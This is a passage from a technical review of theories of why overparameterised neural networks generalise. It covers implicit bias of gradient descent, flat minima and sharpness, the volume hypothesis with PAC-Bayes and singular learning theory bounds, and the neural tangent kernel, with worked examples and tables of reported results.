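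Gradient descent never changes the weights along (2, −1), because that direction is perpendicular to the training input. The component of the initial weights in that direction remains after training and affects predictions for inputs unlike the training data. In fine-tuning, the initial weights are those of the pre-trained model.

Starting with weights near zero creates the preference for small weights that the second descent of the double-descent curve depends on. But small weights do not always generalise best. If the true answer for (1, 0) were 3, starting at (3, 0) would have worked better. Zhang and colleagues warned that the norm of the weights does not predict how well a solution generalises, and called it "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

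### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score for the correct label. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, but only their direction affects the predicted labels.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. This happens because an example with a high score m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. For inputs of similar size, an example with a score of 10 therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow,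 only the examples nearest the boundary still influence its position.

The theorem requires data that a linear boundary can separate, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough step size. The weights can start anywhere, because they grow until their starting values are negligible. But convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the largest-margin direction shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The distance reached after 1,000 steps halves by about a million steps, and halves again by about a trillion. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why training can keep improving a classifier after it has fitted every example. They add that the result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias.

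Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks have this property if their units add no constant terms. The proof assumes that the loss has an exponential tail and that training at some point lowers it enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. For ReLU networks, it also assumes infinitesimally small steps. Once the loss is that low, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, never decreases.

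The conclusion is weaker than for linear models because the weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not have it, just as a point with zero slope may not be the lowest. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that such directions are at least locally optimal in certain two-layer networks if no hidden unit has an input of exactly zero on any training example. When Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST with a constant step size, the adjusted margin was still growing after 10,000 passes through the data, but had only reached about 0.00018. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

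A large margin can guarantee good performance on new data, though under strong assumptions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound proportional to 1/(nγ²), for n examples and a margin of γ, so doubling the margin cuts the bound to a quarter. Here γ is the margin of a linear model that approximates the network near its starting weights. The proof also requires a layer width that grows as L¹⁶/γ⁸ for L layers. With three layers and γ = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is far more than any real network has.

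### Small starts and low rank

Layers multiply weights together, which changes the bias even without any nonlinearity. In matrix factorisation, the model is a table of numbers W, such as the similarities between pairs of films, and the training data contains only some of its entries. Gradient descent adjusts a matrix U, where W = UUᵀ, rather than W itself. The rank of W is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If a table has low rank, a modest number of entries can be enough to work out the rest.

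Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements. Gradient descent on a factorisation of the matrix, with small steps and small starting weights, recovered it well, even though the factors were large enough to produce a matrix of any rank. Gradient descent on the matrix entries themselves fitted the same measurements but reconstructed the matrix less accurately.

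Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case in which training sees the whole target matrix and takes infinitesimal steps. If every pattern starts with strength α, a pattern whose strength in the target is μ has this strength in the model at time t:

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

Suppose a model has to learn two patterns with target strengths 4 and 1, and both start at strength α = 10⁻⁶. At t = 3, their strengths are about 4.0 and 0.0004, so the model is nearly rank one. The weaker pattern doesn't reach 0.998 until t = 10. With α = 0.5, the patterns grow together, reaching 3.5 and 0.73 at t = 0.5. If only part of the matrix is measured and the first few patterns are enough to fit the measurements, then from a small start the loss reaches zero before the other patterns have grown.

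Li, Luo and Lyu also showed that, for a wide range of losses, gradient descent from a vanishingly small initialisation follows the same path as a procedure that begins with rank one and raises the rank only when it gets stuck. The result again assumes infinitesimal steps, and a single strongest direction for improvement at each stage.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues had proposed a different description, that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the total strength of all the patterns. They proved it for infinitesimal steps, starting values that approach zero and measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Li, Luo and Lyu found a counterexample to the general claim. A preference for small norms can also conflict with one for low rank. Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 in both off-diagonal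 places, 0 in one corner and a missing entry in the other. Filling the gap with 0 gives the smallest norm, but filling it with a huge number brings the table closer to rank one, because a single pattern then dominates. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied simple problems in which training moves towards lower rank in this way while every norm grows without limit.

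Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that adding layers strengthens the preference for low rank. They suspected that no single norm can describe this bias and that theorists may need to follow the training process in detail. If so, the bias of a large nonlinear network is unlikely to have a simple formula.

### Flat minima and gradient noise

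For ordinary networks, many researchers have instead used flatness to explain generalisation. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better because their weights can be specified less precisely, which makes the network simpler to describe. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this explanation works only if gradient descent also favours flat minima, perhaps because they take up more of the parameter space.

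Mini-batch noise is another reason to expect this. Suppose a weight fits two examples exactly, and the loss has curvature 0 on one and 30 on the other. With η = 0.1, full-gradient descent uses the average curvature of 15 and multiplies any deviation from the minimum by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at each step, so the weight returns to the minimum. With one random example per step, the multiplier is either 1 or −2. The deviation never shrinks and about half the steps double it, so the weight moves away. Training with small batches can therefore move away from minima where training with large batches would settle.

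This fits an influential finding by Keskar and colleagues, which *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) summarises, that large batches tend to end at sharp minima and small batches at flatter ones. In a small study, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), Johannsen found 11.8 times as much curvature in the steepest direction after large-batch training as after small-batch training, and a test error 1.61 percentage points higher.

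### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that flatness depends on how the weights represent a function. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. For the training example x = 1, y = 1, the sharpness at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), but both networks make the same predictions on new data. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp. If flatness is measured by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every such minimum is infinitely flat.

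One reply is that rescaling can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, as *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) notes. In the example, w₁w₂ = 1, so w₁² + w₂² cannot fall below 2. Each function therefore has a flattest version. If even that version is too sharp for the step size, gradient descent cannot settle on the function.

Other researchers have used a different measure, adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, so that (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally sharp. Early evidence in its favour came from small image collections. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested it on modern networks, including fine-tuned image and language models. Across 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error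 was close to zero or negative. Overall, sharpness followed settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt depending on the task. In several cases, sharper models did better on out-of-distribution data.

Theory gives counterexamples too. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even when the loss is convex. With the logistic loss, the landscape flattens as the training loss approaches zero, and *Does Flatness imply Generalization* proves that some of the resulting flat solutions do badly on new data. In its experiments, gradient descent did not end at these solutions, especially when there were many examples. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes judging sharpness together with the complexity of the learned function, instead of always preferring flatness. Changing the measure answers the rescaling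 objection, but flatness still doesn't reliably predict which of two networks will generalise better.

### The edge of stability

Sharpness still limits where training can end. In the full-gradient runs that Cohen and colleagues studied, it hovers around 2/η, where η is the step size, so a larger step size rules out more solutions. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen, Damian and colleagues later described the average path of the weights in this regime. When the weights swing by ±δ along the steepest direction, the average gradient is approximately the ordinary gradient plus ½δ² times the gradient of the sharpness. The extra term pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and the swings settle at the size that holds the sharpness steady.

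Training with mini-batches imposes a related limit on curvature. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) removes the effect of rescaling and adds up the curvature in all remaining directions. If the weights fit the data exactly and small deviations do not grow on average, this total is at most 2B/η for squared loss, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the limit is 320 for batches of 16 and 2,560 for batches of 128. Miyagawa also uses this limit to derive a bound on test error, which holds only if the training examples cover the input space closely enough.

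How much a limit on sharpness helps generalisation depends on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with a sharpness of at most 2/η, where η is the step size. A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary. If the inputs lie on a sphere, a boundary can separate one point from all the others, and a unit that responds to only one example adds little to the average curvature. Liang and colleagues proved that, on such data, a network with no more hidden units than examples can fit any labels while its sharpness stays low. For 1,000 examples with labels of 1 or −1, a network can fit the labels with a sharpness of 1.003, so a solution that purely memorises them is stable at any step size up to nearly 2.

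If the inputs lie on a few lines, a boundary usually separates many points at once, so fitting one label without affecting others is much harder. For inputs spread over a few m-dimensional balls, the gap between training and test loss shrinks at least as fast as n to the power of −1/(2m + 4), where n is the number of training examples, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. Even for lines, where m = 1, halving this bound takes 64 times as much data.

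Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained networks on noisy labels in 50 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1. With inputs on a sphere, the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values at the training points was 1.02, so the network had memorised almost all the noise. With inputs on 20 lines, the difference was 0.07. Networks also fitted noisy labels quickly when the inputs were random vectors, but resisted fitting them for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST digits. The theory covers only two-layer networks, but it may explain why the same training procedure can generalise on photographs and memorise noise on other data.

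### Whether networks forget their starting point

In the simple models, the starting point has a lasting effect in linear regression, eventually stops mattering in linear classification, and helps to set the rank in matrix factorisation. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured the effect of the starting point in deep image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by varying the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. The table gives the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy across these scales, for a nine-layer network trained with batches of 128.

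| Training recipe | Difference in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, η = 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, η = 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, η = 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe: SGD, η = 0.1, momentum, weight decay, augmentation | 0.0 |

With SGD at the lowest step size, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed the difference. The standard recipe reached 94.2% at batch size 128, the highest accuracy in the study.

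Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model whose output is the product of two weights and the input. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves the difference between the squares of the two weights, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. In the two-weight ReLU network, starting at (0.25, 1) leads to about (0.80, 1.25) instead of (1, 1). Weight decay removes the difference at a rate per step proportional to ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. For mini-batch noise the rate is proportional to η²/B, where B is the batch size, and for Adam it is proportional to η. For SGD at the lowest step size, η²/B adds up to only about 0.012 over 5,000 passes, which is why longer training did not help.

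These results strongly support the claim that training affects generalisation, since networks with the same architecture, data and near-perfect fit differed by more than 25 points. They also show that the bias is not a fixed property of gradient descent. The smooth, small-step training that many of the theorems assume did worst from large starting weights, and the best recipe included explicit measures against overfitting. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights, and only in image classifiers, so language models may behave differently. Every run used some form of gradient descent, so the results don't show whether weights that fit equally well but were found another way would generalise just as well.

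## The view that most solutions which fit the data are simple

Some researchers attribute good generalisation mainly to the architecture rather than to gradient descent. They argue that most weight settings that fit the training data compute fairly simple functions, and that simple functions tend to predict real data well. If so, gradient descent only has to find some perfect fit, and the solutions found by almost any other search method would generalise about as well. Researchers call this view the volume hypothesis because it implies that solutions which generalise well fill most of the volume of parameter space where the network fits the data.

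### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied untrained networks. Their smallest network had seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network could compute almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

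Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one should turn up about once in 89 draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues also wrote out each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its complexity with a method from data compression. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The distribution of the random weights made little difference.

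A rough reason is that a complicated function needs many weights to take particular values, while a simple one leaves most of them free. If the final unit has a large enough positive constant term, for example, the output is 1 for every input, almost whatever the other weights are. Valle Pérez and colleagues also applied a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions:

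P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a random network computes f, K(f) is the approximate length of f's shortest description in bits, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound is only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that simple ones are common, which is why the experiment matters.

This simplicity bias has to be strong to have any effect, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the network is about 500 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 10.

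In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the simplicity bias is weaker. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, a smooth function, in place of ReLU, because the bias of such networks weakens as the standard deviation of their random weights increases. At a standard deviation of 1, the higher probability of each simple function nearly cancelled out the greater number of complex ones. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random networks nearly always computed one.

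They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Fully connected image classifiers also did worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when their starting weights were more spread out.

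Das and colleagues found that large starting weights also change what gradient descent does, which weakens this comparison. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the outcome without simulating any training. They multiplied the probability that a random network has a given complexity by the probability that the most accurate functions of that complexity fit the training set. The result reproduced the main trends in the functions that a variant of SGD found, for both weight scales.

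### From volume to a bound on error

A short argument links volume to generalisation. Suppose a fraction p of all parameter settings compute the true function. Someone draws settings at random and keeps the first that fits all n training examples.

A setting with error ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and all n right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). So on average, settings with an error of ε or more that still fit the data make up at most e^(−εn) of the whole space. The settings that compute the true function always fit, and they make up p of the space. The probability that the chosen setting has an error of ε or more is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. This becomes small once ε is a little larger than

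ln(1/p)/n

Even if only one setting in 10¹⁰⁰ computes the true function (p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰), ln(1/p) is about 230, and with 50,000 examples the error is about 0.5%. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) relates this to the classical theory. It takes about 1/p guesses to find the true function, so the procedure generalises as if it were choosing from a class of 1/p functions.

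Description-length bounds use the same idea for a solution that someone has already found. Fix a way of encoding functions as strings of bits before seeing the data, so that no complete string is the beginning of another. The classical bound for a finite class divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, equally among all the functions. If a function with a K-bit description instead gets a share of 2^(−K), the bound becomes

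gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.26. If the network also fits every example, the previous argument, with p = 2^(−K), lowers this bound to about 0.14. The uncompressed weights of the CIFAR-10 network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment take up 51.2 million bits, so they would need to be compressed about 5,000-fold to reach 10,000 bits.

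PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this from single functions to weighted collections of them. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Valle Pérez and colleagues used one that replaces p with P, the probability that a random network gives every training example its correct label:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The error here is the average over random networks that fit the data. P is far too small to measure by sampling, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it from the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a normal distribution that can be calculated. The table shows their results for 10,000 training images, which they sorted into two groups of five classes each. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures.

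| Data | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

Most of these bounds are informative, though they are 1.5 to 6 times the true error. The bound of 0.134 for MNIST implies that P is roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. Coin tosses would produce the right 10,000 labels with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so even before training the network is far more likely than chance to produce them. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, the bounds rose along with the true errors, which bounds that ignore the labels could not do.

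All of this assumes that gradient descent picks a perfect fit more or less at random. The argument with p also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the network can compute the true function.

### Lifting a small network into a large one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a bound without having to estimate p. They assume that a small ReLU network, with w units in each of d layers, computes the true function to within a small tolerance. They then consider a larger network of width W and depth D, and choose its weights uniformly at random from all the settings within a fixed range that fit the training data. The probability that its output on a new input is off by more than the tolerance is at most

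Õ(wdWD/n)

The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof counts the ways to build the small network into the large one, which Madhow and Wang call lifting. In every layer, w units copy the small network and the remaining, spare units stay switched off. A spare unit stays off if it has a strongly negative constant term and only weak connections from the copied units. The weights that lead out of the spare units then multiply zero, so they can take any value. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, a layer has a million weights, of which 990,000 lead out of spare units and only 10,000 have to be close to particular values.

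Suppose each constrained weight must fall within a fraction 1/q of its range. There are about wW of these weights in each of the D layers, so p is at least about q^(−wWD), and ln(1/p)/n is at most about wWD ln q/n. The factor d in the theorem comes from ln q. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the weights of a deeper network may need to be more precise. An earlier proof by Buzaglo and colleagues restricted weights to a fixed set of values, because exact copies have no volume when weights can vary continuously. Madhow and Wang instead let each copied weight vary slightly.

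If 3 layers of 10 units are enough to explain the data, and the large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Doubling the width doubles the bound but roughly quadruples the number of weights. The theorem therefore shows that extra width does limited harm, but it doesn't explain why wider networks often generalise better.

The theorem also covers the case where an adversary changes m of the labels by a limited amount. The bound then becomes Õ(W(wD + m)d/n), provided the network is large enough and its weights can take large enough values. In the proof, a few extra units per layer produce narrow spikes at the corrupted examples. The network then fits the wrong labels, is correct almost everywhere else, and is still small enough to lift. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least roughly W times that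 share, so for W = 1,000 it is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

Nobody could train a large network by this kind of random selection, and Madhow and Wang call the rule unrealistic. They chose it to isolate the effect of the architecture, and they prove that when a small network explains the data, good generalisation does not require any help from the optimiser. The proof leaves open whether gradient descent behaves like a random draw, and whether a small enough network exists for photographs or language.

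### Volume near the lowest loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures volume more precisely. A network with real-valued outputs rarely computes the true function exactly, so the theory considers all parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more settings do nearly as well as the best one.

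For a single weight w, the loss w² is below ε = 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of length 0.02. The loss w⁴ is below the same ε when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of length 0.2. In general, the lengths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so the ratio of the second to the first grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the second range is 100 times as long as the first.

For a model with k parameters and a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ is k/2. For a neural network, λ is usually smaller, because some changes to the weights leave the function the same. In the network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), the perfect fits to the example x = 1, y = 1 form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Rescaling the weights doesn't change λ, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness doesn't apply to it.

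With n examples, a learner can't distinguish average losses that differ by less than about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ), so ln(1/p)/n becomes (λ ln n)/n. Watanabe proved a sharper result for a Bayesian learner, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. With enough data, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about λ/n.

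A Bayesian learner also trades accuracy against complexity automatically. It favours regions of parameter space where nL + λ ln n is small, where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ measures complexity. If one region's loss is 0.001 lower than another's but its λ is 10 higher, the learner favours the simpler region up to about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that.

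These results give values rather than upper bounds, which few other theories of generalisation do. But they apply to Bayesian learners with a lot of data. Researchers still have to show how closely SGD resembles such a learner, and why real data should lead to a small λ.

### Training without gradients

If volume is the main cause of generalisation, training methods that don't use gradients should work about as well as gradient descent. Early evidence supported this. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compared 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods on the same image network, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) compared the probability that SGD ends at a particular function with the probability that a random network that fits the data computes that function. The second probability was again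 estimated using infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across a range of architectures and datasets, and the remaining differences depended on the training settings.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues made the most direct case for this view in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They first showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples but get five test examples wrong. Ordinary training doesn't end at such solutions. They then trained networks with several methods that use no gradients. One of these, guess and check, draws random weights until a network fits every training example. With small training sets, they found that the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD.

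Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this result to poor starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image networks on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which label the network outputs.

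Large weights produce large outputs. Once a network with large outputs classifies the training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops before it can move the decision boundary away from the examples. Well-trained networks must therefore be a small, unusually good part of the perfect fits, at least with 16 examples. Peleg and Hein also found that SGD did better with wider networks, while width had little effect on guess and check. Both methods did worse with deeper networks.

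In theory, too, the answer depends on the architecture. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation as a way to fill in missing table entries. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the factors become wider, while gradient descent can do better, and that guess and check improves as the number of factors grows. A rough explanation is that each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries become nearly independent and the known ones are little help in predicting the rest. In a product of many random matrices, a few patterns tend to dominate, so the table is close to low rank even without training.

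Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows, so Pakman and colleagues used a sampling method from physics. It takes a random walk through the weights and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The record of the walk gives an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination. The networks had 75,958 weights, each either −1 or 1, and sorted images into ten classes. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table shows the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, next to the average test accuracy after training with the full gradient.

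| Data | Training examples | Random perfect fit | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training has the greatest advantage when data is scarce, and that this advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. This would explain why Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets, found that typical networks that fit the training data perfectly often matched or beat networks trained with SGD.

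The MNIST figures are less clear than this conclusion suggests. As the number of examples rose from 30 to 600, the accuracy gap fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the random fits' errors to the trained networks' errors rose from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. For a deeper network on MNIST, even the accuracy gap grew, from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600.

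The results partly support both explanations. A network picked at random from those that fit 600 training digits perfectly classifies 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the architecture and the data account for much of the generalisation. Networks trained by gradient descent make about half as many errors. Mini-batch noise did not cause this improvement, because on MNIST the full gradient did better than mini-batches in every comparison. However, these are tiny networks with two-valued weights, and no one has made the same measurement on a large language model.

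### Simple in what language?

Many researchers now explain such results by saying that networks generalise because they tend to learn functions that are individually simple, and often call this Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems require a small class of functions, but allow each function in it to be as complicated as one likes. They know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, and they argue that the familiar name hides a substantial assumption about the world.

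The argument from volume partly avoids this objection, because its proof does not depend on any notion of simplicity. It works for any weighting of functions that someone fixes before seeing the data, even one that favours complicated functions. But the bound is useful only if the weighting gives a large enough share to the true function or something close to it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about compression bounds, which are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen encoding.

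No function is short in every encoding, and a network's architecture determines which functions count as simple. If someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, labelling them stays exactly as simple for a fully connected network with independent random weights, because its first layer treats all pixels alike. A convolutional network builds its features from small patches of neighbouring pixels, so the shuffled task should be much harder for it. The 33-point difference between the fully connected network and Inception in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests how much the choice of architecture can matter. This dependence on architecture is also a difficulty for arguments that use simplicity to predict the aims of AI systems.

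Whether real data is simple in a given network's terms is an empirical question. The estimates of P suggest that handwritten digits are. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why real data might be simple, without endorsing any. The world may be simple, though they think this explains little. People may also collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the assumption that data is simple may hold only in particular fields.

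Even with a fixed description language, the preferred solution changes with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a learner that minimises the length of its description plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples. They note that this description length depends on the learner, whose algorithm may already contain knowledge about the task.

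Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per example. A rule based on the bird's body takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. A third rule, which adds memorised quirks of each place where the photographs were taken, takes 10,000 bits and wastes none. The learner uses the background rule up to 6,000 examples, then the body rule up to 180,000, then the third rule, and only the body rule would still work in a new place.

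Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits that also carried a misleading colour and a watermark specific to their source. As the training set grew, the networks changed which features they relied on in the order the theory predicted. Training on more data can therefore move a network from a shortcut to a sound rule, and then to a rule that fails on data from other sources.

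## The view that networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first

The previous two views concern where training ends, whereas this one concerns how the error falls during training. It holds that gradient descent removes some kinds of error much faster than others, and that it tends to fit patterns shared by many examples sooner than it fits noise. A network can then learn most of what generalises before it has memorised much else.

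### How a step on one example changes other outputs

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on a single example x′ with squared loss. Write e(x′) = f(x′) − y′ for the error and ∇f(x′) for the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. The gradient of the loss is e(x′)∇f(x′), so the step changes the parameters by −ηe(x′)∇f(x′). To find the effect on another input x, multiply each parameter's change by the slope of f(x) for that parameter, and add up the results. For small steps, this gives

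change in f(x) ≈ −η K(x, x′) e(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

In the two-weight network with both weights at 0.5, K(1, 1) is 0.5, K(3, 1) is 1.5 and K(−1, 1) is zero. This is why one step on x = 1 raised the output at x = 3 three times as much as the output at x = 1, and did not change the output at x = −1. The formula predicts rises of 0.15 at x = 1 and 0.45 at x = 3. The actual rises were 0.17 and 0.52, because the slopes changed during the step.

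### Fast and slow directions

With n training examples, the effects of all the errors add up. If e is the list of errors and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values, one step on the average loss changes e to

e − (η/n)Ke

Such a table has n perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, which it stretches without turning. Each direction is a pattern of errors across the examples. Let λ be the stretch along one of them, divided by n. If the kernel stays fixed, a step multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηλ and doesn't mix it with the others, so after t steps the remaining fraction is

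(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

This is the rule for a parameter in a quadratic valley, applied to errors. With η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its starting value in a direction where λ = 1, but only to 95% where λ = 0.01. Reducing the error to 0.1% in the slower direction takes about 1,380 steps.

Suppose a network is trained on two very similar photographs, and K is 1.01 for each photograph with itself and 0.99 between the two. One direction is the error they have in common, with λ = (1.01 + 0.99)/2 = 1, and the other is the difference between their errors, with λ = (1.01 − 0.99)/2 = 0.01. Both photographs show cats and should be labelled 1, but the second is mislabelled 0. If both outputs start at 0, ten steps with η = 0.5 bring them to about 0.52 and 0.48. The network has learned the average label almost completely but has barely begun to learn the difference between the labels.

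Random labelling mistakes often differ between similar examples, and fitting those differences requires the slow directions. Independent noise of equal size on every example also spreads evenly, on average, over all directions. If 10 directions out of 1,000 are fast, they contain about 1% of the noise, whereas a real pattern may lie almost entirely within them. Stopping training early would then keep most of the pattern and little of the noise, which Jacot and colleagues suggested as a theoretical motivation for early stopping. The argument fails if the pattern lies in slow directions, which depends on the architecture and starting weights.

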